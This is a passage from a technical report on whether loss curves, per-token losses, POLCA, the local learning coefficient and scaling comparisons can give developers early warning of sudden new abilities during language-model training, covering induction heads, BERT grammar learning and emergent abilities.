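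The training text matters too. Aoyama and colleagues describe it by its frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same context. Reliability is the share of these repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four, A and E, are followed by the same token as before. B is now followed by E instead of C, and F ends the sequence, so the reliability is 0.5.

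The researchers then trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of frequency and reliability. Induction heads never formed when reliability was only 0.1, however often tokens recurred. Overall, their strength was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. This makes sense because copying an earlier continuation only helps if continuations tend to repeat. On natural text, the heads also failed to form in models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain few repeated pairs.

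For this one ability, a forecast from the training settings is better than a loss alarm because the forecast is available before the run begins. But like the progress measures for modular addition, it works only for an ability researchers already know how to measure.

The formula may also fail at very long contexts, where finding the right earlier token gets harder, as Zucchet and colleagues found in their experiments on sparse attention. Early emergence of induction heads is also not a reliable sign of a better model. When Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at 1,024 tokens and the amount of training text fixed, the final held-out loss was lowest at a batch size of 64. Larger batches produced induction heads sooner but left the model worse at prediction.

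### Grammar in BERT

In the second visible drop, unlike in the induction bump, the loss starts to fall before the ability shows up in tests. For *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT models on Wikipedia and books. BERT is a masked language model, meaning it fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In all three runs, each from a different random start, the loss fell sharply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At their batch size, that is about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens into training, or 2–3% of the planned million steps.

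The drop had two parts. At its start, some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another might link it to "builds". Chen and colleagues measured this by comparing the heads' attention with the grammatical links annotated in newspaper articles. The model's scores after fine-tuning on a range of language tasks also jumped at this point.

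The attention structure then levelled off while the loss kept falling. During this second part of the drop, accuracy rose sharply on BLiMP, a test built from sentence pairs like those in Muckatira and colleagues' experiment. The jumps remained when the researchers replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous measures, so they weren't caused by the choice of metric.

To find out whether the attention structure was necessary for the grammatical ability, they changed the training objective:

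$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss, D(i) is the set of words that depend grammatically on word i, and γ is the strongest attention between the two words. A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the average results were:

| Treatment of the attention structure | Ordinary loss | BLiMP accuracy | Language-task score |
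|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal training) | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the jump in grammar. This is much better evidence than a coincidence in timing, but it doesn't show that the structure is necessary for all grammar learning. The model still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where chance is 0.5, so it had learned a fair amount of grammar in some other way. Suppressing the structure only briefly helped a little, but that advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

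The suppressed models had their own sudden drop in loss at about step 6,000, but no jump in grammar followed. A loss alarm would fire at this drop just as it would at the later one in normal training. Chen and colleagues think these models had found a competing strategy that normal training partly crowds out. The models with the structure promoted had the same average grammar score as the normal ones despite a far worse loss, 2.39 against 1.77. The level of the loss is therefore a poor guide to this ability when the training objective changes.

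The researchers got the worst models when they lifted the suppression in the middle of the early drop. These models did worse on every measure than those for which they lifted it before or after the drop. Chen and colleagues suggest that a misstep at such a moment can do lasting damage. If a developer responds to an alarm by adjusting the settings partway through a drop, that might carry the same risk. Pausing and then resuming from a complete checkpoint under the same settings shouldn't, because it leaves the training process unchanged.

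### Would an alarm on these drops be useful?

The induction bump gives little advance warning of better in-context learning, because the improvement happens during the bump. Even Howe's best loss rule gave almost no warning. Howe got far more warning from previous-token heads, which fits other researchers' finding that the bump has two stages and that these heads start to form in the first. Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy on repeated random sequences rose shortly after the induction heads formed. Accuracy changes only when the correct token becomes the model's top choice, and the token may first have to move up thousands of places in the model's ranking.

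BERT looks more promising, since the loss began to plunge before the grammar scores took off. Both events still fell within the same 10,000 steps, and some of that lead disappears once the alarm has to work in real time. Chen and colleagues located each sudden change with the formula

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\,\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

which finds the step where a measure f speeds up the most. It compares the change over the next Δ steps with the change over the previous Δ. In the paper's worked example Δ is 5,000 steps, so a developer using that setting would have to wait 5,000 steps after the break to compute it, and would have to compare it with every other point in the run to know that it was the largest. A shorter Δ would give a faster alarm, but it would also react to more of the ordinary noise in the curve.

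Both drops also come very early in training. With batches of 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, a frontier model would form induction heads after about 130 updates, or 2 billion tokens, if the formula from Aoyama and colleagues held beyond the range they tested. That is about 0.01% of a 15-trillion-token run like K2-Horizon's.

Steep falls in loss are normal early in training. With the 65,536-token vocabulary that Olsson and colleagues used, a model that gives every token equal probability has a loss of 11.1 nats, and most of the fall from there happens quickly. An alarm would have to detect when an already steep curve becomes steeper. It would also need a complete record from the first updates, and public checkpoints often start too late even for research on the subject. Aoyama and colleagues could use Pythia but not the OLMo models, whose earliest checkpoint was saved after 4 billion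 tokens of training.

The abilities are too basic to justify a pause. Two-layer models with 50 million parameters learn induction, as did every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues trained with the standard architecture. Basic grammar falls as far short of Karnofsky's standard as copying does. A developer who stopped at the bump would be right that the model had just gained an important ability, but would have no reason to keep the run stopped. Ignoring alarms from the first few percent of training would avoid these unnecessary pauses, but it would also exclude both of the visible drops that make a loss alarm attractive.

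Olsson and colleagues point out that the loss curve is an average over a huge number of tokens, so a change has to be widespread to be visible on it at all. This is a good reply to another possible objection, that induction accounts for only a small part of the total loss and researchers may have read too much into a slight bump that is easy to miss on a curve covering the whole run.

Their figures support this. During the window, the loss at the 500th token fell about a quarter of a nat more than the loss at the 50th, which is about a hundred times the 0.0023-nat fall in the example of a skill that affects one token in a thousand. Induction is visible in the loss because almost every text repeats names and phrases.

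The reply makes visible drops more significant, but it also limits what an alarm can detect. An ability produces a bump like this one only if it improves predictions across a large share of ordinary text. Being able to guide a novice through making a weapon helps predict very little of that text, so a model could become much better at giving such guidance without any visible change in the overall loss.

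## Abilities that appear while the total loss stays smooth

The effect of a new skill on the total loss is simple to calculate. Suppose the skill matters for a fraction f of the tokens in the training text, and learning it lowers the average loss on those tokens from a to b. If nothing else changes, the total loss falls by

$$\Delta L = f\,(a-b)$$

Suppose a model learns a skill that matters for one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens from 4 nats to 1. The model's typical probability for the right token rises from about 2% to 37%, but the total loss falls by only 0.0003 nats. A skill that lowers the loss on a tenth of all tokens by just 0.5 nats reduces the total by 0.05 nats, about 170 times as much.

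Random variation is enough to hide a change of 0.0003 nats. If losses on individual tokens typically differ from the average by about 3 nats, the mean over a batch of 16.8 million independent tokens varies by about 0.0007 nats from one batch to the next. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the actual variation is larger.

Testing every checkpoint on the same held-out text removes most of this noise, but the loss is also falling for other reasons. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) measured a fall from 3.73 to 2.68 nats between steps 1,000 and 10,000 in Pythia 160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. At that rate, the loss falls by 0.0003 nats in less than three steps. The decline slows later in training, but a monitor would still have to distinguish one tiny improvement from all the others.

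The fraction f depends on the training text, not on how dangerous the skill is. If a developer switches to a mix with more biology papers, f rises for biological skills and a jump in one of them becomes easier to see in the total loss, though the switch itself also moves the loss. A developer who averages the loss over only the relevant tokens would see the whole 3-nat fall, but would have to know which tokens to pick.

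### How sudden gains could add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that models learn in small, indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and the model either has it or doesn't. Their theory assumes that some quanta are useful more often than others, that a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first, and that usefulness falls off as a power law. The k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of tokens

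$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where α sets how quickly usefulness declines and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the shares add up to one. If each quantum lowers the loss from a to b on the tokens it helps with, a model that has learned the first n has a total loss of

$$L_n = b + (a-b)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; b + \frac{a-b}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

This is a smooth power law in n, which is the shape that real loss curves tend to follow as models grow. But the model gets there in separate steps, each of size $p_k(a-b)$, which is the dilution formula again with $p_k$ in place of f. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 from the losses of Pythia models. With that value and a fall of 3 nats per skill, the steps would be:

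| Skill's rank | Share of tokens it helps with | Fall in total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 13 | 0.24 |
| 100th | 1 in 1,900 | 0.0016 |
| 10,000th | 1 in 270,000 | 0.00001 |

The skill that matters for one token in 10,000 would rank about 475th. Under this model, visible drops should appear only near the start of training, where researchers have found them. A smooth curve later would be no evidence that the AI system had stopped gaining abilities suddenly.

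To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 versions of the sparse parity task at once, with some versions much more common than others. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the total loss fell smoothly.

When a model has fewer skills to learn, the individual steps are visible in its loss curve. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues at New York University, describes a small transformer trained to compute 16 separate parities. Its loss curve had long plateaus and sharp drops, and the model learned one parity at each drop.

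The pattern is less clear in language than in the parity task. When Michaud and colleagues compared losses on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes, a few tokens improved all at once but most improved at several sizes. They call the first kind "monogenic", meaning that it depends on one quantum, and the second "polygenic", meaning that it depends on many. They also looked for quanta directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which changes to the weights would improve each prediction. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, against a predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this is weak support. The method needed so much computation that they applied it only to the smallest model, with 19 million parameters outside its embeddings.

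Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete. Calling a token polygenic can explain almost any gradual improvement, and they acknowledge that a single smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp changes could be noise.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the quanta model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. In its alternative, the "Domino" model, skills are learned one after another, but the paper doesn't claim that this fully describes real training either. In several other accounts, which *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews, some skills are prerequisites for others, so frequency alone would not determine the order in which skills are learned.

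### Watching individual tokens

The most direct test on real text is recent. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They recorded its loss on individual held-out tokens throughout the run and fitted an S-shaped curve to each one:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,\big[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i))\big]$$

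Here $\tau_i$ is the time when the loss on token i falls fastest, $\Delta_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the size and sharpness of that fall, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Tokens differed mostly in timing. The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later.

Wang and colleagues then replaced each individual fall with the same average curve, shifted to the time each token was learned, and added the curves up. The sum closely matched the actual speed at which the total loss fell. They got the same result when they varied the amount of data and when they used models of up to about 6 billion parameters.

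This is good evidence that a smooth total loss can be the sum of many separate falls, at a scale where earlier evidence was thin. It's weaker evidence that the falls are sudden, because an S-shaped curve can be steep or shallow. Fitting one to every token also assumes that each token has a single main fall, which may not hold for Michaud and colleagues' polygenic tokens. And a fall in loss on one token is a much smaller change than a new ability.

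The fitted learning times can't serve as an alarm, because $\tau_i$ is the midpoint of the fall in loss and the fit uses the rest of the curve. Wang and colleagues did make some forecasts by extrapolating the loss on whole passages. They used these to choose the training text from which a small model was expected to learn most, and the model reached a given loss about 12% faster. This shows near-term progress on a passage is somewhat predictable, but not that anyone can predict what abilities the model will gain as a result.

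### POLCA: splitting up each change in the loss

If most tokens depend on several skills, even a single token's loss curve averages over those skills and can hide a jump in one of them. Kangaslahti and colleagues try to separate the skills with a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). Training moves a model's weights through a space with millions of dimensions, and POLCA divides each change in a token's loss among particular directions in that space. It assumes that different skills involve different directions.

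1. At regular checkpoints, find the direction in which the loss surface curves most strongly, leaving out directions already on the list, and add it.
2. For each token and each direction b, calculate how much the weights' movement in that direction changed the loss between one checkpoint and the next.
3. Add up these changes over training to get one curve per token per direction, then group tokens whose curves look alike.

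The main part of the second calculation is the slope of the loss in direction b, multiplied by the distance the weights moved that way:

$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature, which turns out to make little difference.

One test of POLCA used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Ordinary loss curves for single tokens were enough to separate the digits of the answer (thousands, hundreds, tens and ones), because the model learned these at different times. But they did not isolate carrying, the skill of adding a 1 from the column to the right. Only 51% of the tokens in their best group involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group.

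In 35.5% of the POLCA groups, the researchers found a "hidden breakthrough" after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. They found none in the groups from ordinary loss curves. With random directions, the POLCA figure dropped to 3.1%.

The POLCA researchers also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. One POLCA group contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and a third contained similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Along the same direction, the component of the loss rose for one of these two groups of phrases as it fell for the other. The automatic labels were based on parts of speech, so they could only identify skills that show up in grammar or word choice.

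The 35.5% figure counts groups that accelerated late, but it does not show that they all improved suddenly. The researchers located each breakthrough with the formula that Chen and colleagues used for BERT, which finds the step where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a step.

Another problem is that these breakthroughs may not be capability jumps. The full loss on the same tokens was much smoother than the component that jumped, and the model's predictions depend on the full loss. If other components offset the jump, the model's performance doesn't jump. POLCA is therefore better for finding what a model learned, and roughly when, than for showing that it suddenly became more capable.

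In its present form, the method also works only in retrospect, because the researchers discard directions along which the loss did not fall over the run as a whole. It also needs frequent checkpoints, every 20 steps for arithmetic and every 200 for English. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that larger models would need directions that take less compute to find and less frequent checkpoints, which would weaken the signal.

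### The same ability at different steps

Researchers can also choose an ability first and then look for when it appears during training. Baherwani and colleagues did this with Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They used ten training runs per size, each starting from different random weights, and tested four simple abilities: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

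In a given run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Pass-or-fail scoring didn't cause the jump, since it showed up in the probability and not just in right or wrong answers. But the training step at which the probability jumped varied widely between runs with models of the same size. Some of the smallest models never learned to copy the string, while all ten runs learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

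These jumps may be less sudden than they look. Most of the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a jump between two of them could have taken that long. Each test also used a single prompt. The researchers found that different prompts for the same task started working at different times, so average accuracy over many prompts would rise more gradually.

To find the cause, they recorded the attention patterns on the prompt from the checkpoint just after a jump and copied them into the checkpoint just before it. Copying only the patterns of the 16 most influential attention heads recovered most of the improvement. This "patching" requires the later checkpoint, so it can't provide advance warning of a jump.

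The result does matter for testing, however, because the earlier model failed the prompt even though it had nearly everything it needed, apart from the ability to look in the right place. If more dangerous abilities develop like this, a model that fails a test outright could be very close to passing it. The experiments don't show that they do, since, as Baherwani and colleagues point out, the tasks are elementary and all the models have fewer than a billion parameters.

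This randomness makes it harder for a developer to use an earlier run as a timetable, but the order of events may be more dependable than the dates. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills emerged in a consistent order across models, starting with copying, then simple string operations and recalling facts, and later multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning. It also reports that models' internal representations could be used to predict training curves for composite tasks on which the models hadn't been tested, explaining 68–84% of the variation on average. This method fills in missing test results and doesn't by itself give advance notice, but it suggests that once a model has the component skills, it is sensible to start testing for what they make possible together.

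### Jumps inside the model that accuracy does not show

An internal change can be abrupt even when the ability it supports improves smoothly. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on inputs that each showed four items with their labels, then a new item for the model to label. The same item had different labels under three tasks, so the model had to infer the task from the examples. Similarly, someone who sees "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo" can infer that the answer for Italy should be its capital, not its currency.

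With one attention head per layer, the model learned in three visible jumps:

| Accuracy | What the model used |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | Only the new item, so it was guessing between the three tasks |
| About 75% | The new item and the labels in the examples, but not which item each label belonged to |
| 100% | The complete pairs of items and labels |

Three measures of the attention patterns changed abruptly at the same times as accuracy. With several heads per layer, these measures still jumped, but accuracy rose more smoothly because different heads could develop different strategies in parallel.

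Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the same thing could be happening in large language models with smooth loss curves, which is plausible. A monitor on these measures would catch changes that the loss conceals, but it would also go off when the model's performance was improving only slowly, because an abrupt internal change is not sufficient for a capability jump. It is not necessary either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that an ability can appear suddenly although the mechanism behind it has developed gradually.

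The attention measures are very cheap to compute, but Minegishi and colleagues designed them around the strategies that their toy model used.

### The local learning coefficient

One internal measure doesn't require researchers to know what they are looking for. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, describes the shape of the loss surface around a model's current weights. Some small changes to the weights raise the loss and others leave it almost the same. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the local minimum. As ε shrinks, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

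$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. For a model with a single weight w and a loss of $w^2$, the low-loss region has a width proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, the LLC is 1/4. A lower LLC therefore means there are more ways to alter the weights without harm, and researchers often read it as a sign of a simpler model.

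Nobody can compute this volume directly for a transformer. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC by making many small random moves around each checkpoint's weights $w^*$, with a pull back towards the start, and recording how much the loss rose on average:

$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\,\big]$$

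Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on n samples, and β controls how strongly the random moves favour low loss. Strictly, the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in training hasn't reached, but the estimates were stable when the pull was strong enough.

They tracked a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and marked a new stage of training wherever the LLC curve briefly levelled off. They then looked for what had changed in each stage:

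| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common phrases of three or four tokens and starts to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The induction bump has two stages when measured by the LLC. In the first, between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the LLC fell while the loss changed only slightly. In the second, the LLC rose as the induction heads formed and the loss came down. By this measure, the model became simpler just before it gained a new ability. Hoogland and colleagues don't have a full explanation for this.

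The LLC began to fall 2,000 steps before the stage in which induction heads formed, so a developer who recognised the fall immediately could have had a useful warning. But Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the whole curve before dividing it into stages, and they never tested the LLC as a forecast. Nobody knows how many of the 2,000 steps would remain once a developer had recognised the fall, or how many false alarms there would be.

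They found an even earlier sign between steps 900 and 6,500. The heads that would later form the induction circuit began to exchange information before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. A developer would have to know which heads to watch to find this sign in real time.

The LLC also shows only that something has changed, not what. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to stand out on the curve. The LLC may therefore have a version of the dilution problem, since it too summarises the whole model in a single number. Later work has measured it for separate parts of a network and for particular kinds of text, which should help.

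It also takes far more compute than reading the loss, because each estimate needs many extra evaluations around a checkpoint. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses the same estimator for language models, with a sampling method that adapts its step sizes to the network.

### An ability that gets worse while the loss improves

Changes in the LLC don't always mean that a model is getting better. In a second, even smaller transformer, which learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples, Hoogland and colleagues saw the LLC fall for a long stretch while the model improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

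Language models can also get temporarily worse at an ordinary task. Dahiya and Blondin gave models unfinished sentences, such as one that mentions Mary and John going to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", and a model that guesses between the two names is right half the time. In Pythia 160M, accuracy fell to 32% at step 2,000 and later recovered to nearly 100%. The loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell throughout this period. The dip also occurred in nine other training runs of the same size, with an average low of 28%, and with different names and sentence templates.

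Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to two mechanisms that develop at different times. The model first develops attention heads that copy a repeated name, which makes "John" more likely. Later, another head learns to suppress the repeated name. When accuracy was lowest, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". A thousand steps later it gave 85%, and accuracy was recovering.

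They tested this account by copying the suppressing head's weights from the end of training into the model at its low point. Accuracy in Pythia 160M rose from 32% to 69%. In models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the transplant produced between 35% and 68% of the total improvement in the model's preference for the right name. The missing head therefore caused a large part of the problem, but not all of it.

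Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo. Information about the repeated name was harmful early in training and became useful later. They don't claim that the same heads are responsible in every model.

This dip is harmless, but it shows two weaknesses in monitoring. A falling loss doesn't guarantee that every ability is improving, including those a developer wants to keep, such as refusing dangerous requests. Benchmark scores also fell at times in the much larger K2-Horizon run without a spike in the loss. Tests of the ability itself can mislead too. A developer who extrapolated from the first 2,000 steps would have concluded that Pythia 160M was getting steadily worse at the task, shortly before it became very good at it.

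A model that knew nothing about the task would score about 50%, so a score well below that means the model has learned something relevant and is using it badly. But the suppressing head could not have given early warning of the recovery, at least with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, because its attention and the model's accuracy rose over the same interval. Dahiya and Blondin also identified the head by studying the fully trained model.

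### What it takes to get a warning

Of the methods that look beneath the total loss, only Howe's has a measured lead time:

| Study | Warning before the ability | What it requires | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None | Losses on individual tokens at many checkpoints; 1,178 GPU-days in all, including training | About 6 billion parameters |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues | None | Curvature calculations and very frequent checkpoints | 40 million |
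| Baherwani and colleagues | None | Checkpoints on both sides of the jump and a separate test of each attention head | 410 million |
| Minegishi and colleagues | None shown | Little computing, but a known strategy to look for | Two-layer toy model |
| Hoogland and colleagues | Possible, not measured | Many extra loss evaluations at each checkpoint | 3 million |
| Dahiya and Blondin | None | Frequent tests of the ability and a fully trained model | 1 billion for the mechanism, 12 billion for related reversals |
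| Howe | Median of 975 steps or more | A known precursor, and comparison runs in which the ability can't form | Two-layer models for forecasts, 1 billion for the order of events |

In public checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, Howe's precursor (the previous-token head) never appeared later than the ability to copy a repeated sequence. After 1 billion tokens of training, OLMo-2 had the precursor but not yet the ability.

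Howe also tried to make this alarm fail, using a new artificial language in which attention to the previous token was useful whether or not a model could ever learn to copy. The alarm went off in all ten runs in which copying was impossible. Howe fixed this by requiring both the precursor and a slight improvement in copying. The combined alarm had no false alarms in either language, and in the new one it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Monitoring a single internal component can therefore mislead a developer when the model has another use for that component.

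The warning time also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the warning time. But across 80 runs the alarm consistently went off about 84% of the way to the ability, so Howe could forecast when the ability would appear by multiplying the time of the alarm by 1.19. For example, after an alarm at step 5,000, the forecast would be around step 5,950. The rule held in all five runs of a final test with a new learning rate.

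Nobody has explained why the figure is 84% or shown that it applies to any ability other than copying. The harder problem is that most of the abilities that worry developers have no known precursor, as Howe acknowledges.

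## Comparisons across model sizes: whether jumps are real and whether loss predicts them

Much of the worry about sudden new abilities comes from comparing finished models of different sizes, not from watching one model train. As developers trained larger language models, the loss fell smoothly, but scores on some tests stayed near chance for several sizes and then rose sharply. If those jumps are real, a developer could train a model slightly larger than the last one and find that it can do something dangerous. These comparisons also suggest a different rule, which is to pause when the loss reaches a certain level, whether or not it changed suddenly.

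### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extending the trend in the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They gathered dozens of examples from published results. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion parameters, or four- and five-digit numbers until they had 175 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing.

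Failure at the largest available size was also a poor guide to how larger models would do. No GPT-3 model beat chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, when given one example, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed.

The size at which an ability appears can vary between model families. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, perhaps because of better training data. A tripwire based on model size would therefore go out of date as training methods improved. Wei and colleagues suggested looking at loss on general text instead, and plotted MMLU scores against it for two model families. In those families, loss and computing power moved so closely together that plotting scores against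 either one gave similar graphs, so the comparison could not show which was the better predictor.

### The metric argument

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that these jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the model gets credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds with probability $p^{10}$:

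| Success per step | Loss per step (nats) | Average number of steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the success rate from 11% to 60%, while the average number of correct steps only goes from 8 to 9.5. A researcher who gives credit only for fully correct answers therefore sees the model go from usually failing to usually succeeding, even though counting correct steps would show steady progress.

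Schaeffer and colleagues made the same calculation for models of different sizes. They assumed that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, so that a model gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability

$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx \Big[\exp\!\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big)\Big]^{L}$$

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. Nothing in this formula is sudden. But on the usual graph, where each step along the axis multiplies the model's size, long answers produce a curve that stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

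"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether jumps come from the way answers are scored. The jumps disappeared when the researchers counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong. When they used more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums scored above chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, where over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. This shows which rules go with reported jumps, but not that every jump would vanish under a different rule, which the researchers checked directly only for some tasks.

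For safety, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, because a person following a model's instructions for making a weapon needs every step to work. That score does rise from 11% to 60%, so an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, went too far in suggesting that the paper might end the worry about unpredictable abilities in larger models. The argument does offer a better way to forecast, because a developer who measures the individual steps can predict the jump.

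If this argument is right, an alarm on sudden changes in loss would never go off, because the loss falls smoothly while success on the whole task rises sharply. An alarm set to go off at a particular level of loss could work in principle. If each step is a single token, a task of n steps reaches 50% success when the loss per step falls to ln 2 divided by n, which is about 0.07 nats for ten steps and 0.007 for a hundred. But this is the loss on the steps themselves. If they make up one token in 10,000 of the training text, the improvement from 11% to 60% success lowers the total loss by about 0.00002 nats.

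### Loss thresholds and jumps that survive a continuous metric

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete, because giving credit only for a correct final answer does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps also rises suddenly. They also pointed to jumps on classification tasks, which don't require long answers, though Schaeffer and colleagues can reply that multiple-choice scoring is all or nothing too. Stronger evidence against the scoring explanation comes from cases in which researchers changed the scoring and the jump remained.

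Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their 12 benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and a set of school mathematics problems in each language), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

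When the researchers plotted scores against loss, checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters lay on the same curve. So a small model trained for longer did about as well as a large one with the same loss.

On the two exam benchmarks, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis using the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually, and found the same threshold. They also tried the Brier score, which had made jumps disappear for Schaeffer and colleagues in another model family. This score adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities, so lower is better. It improved before the loss reached 2.2, but until then the models did no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model can lower its score toward 0.75 just by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without getting better at identifying the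 right ones.

This is good evidence that some thresholds are not caused by the scoring rule. It is weaker evidence for sudden jumps, because scores rose gradually once the loss was below 2.2.

For a tripwire on the level of the loss, it is the most encouraging result of these comparisons. A developer who knew the threshold could start testing slightly above it, and a small margin in loss buys a lot of room. Du and colleagues use the standard scaling law for models trained on the same amount of data:

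$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and $N_0$ and α are fitted constants. Suppose $L_\infty$ is 1.7 and α is 0.083, the value that Michaud and colleagues estimated for Pythia. A model that ends its training at a loss of 2.25 would then have to be about three times as large to reach 2.2. The same arithmetic punishes mistakes, since a developer who misjudges the threshold by 0.05 nats is wrong about the critical model size by a factor of three.

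The bigger difficulty is finding the threshold. Du and colleagues found theirs by testing models on both sides of it, which nobody can do for an ability that no model has yet shown. They also warn that loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so the threshold of 2.2 does not apply to a model trained on different data. Training a model to follow instructions can also raise its scores on benchmarks like these, so a finished model may have an ability that its pre-training loss seems to rule out.

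### The same size, but a different outcome

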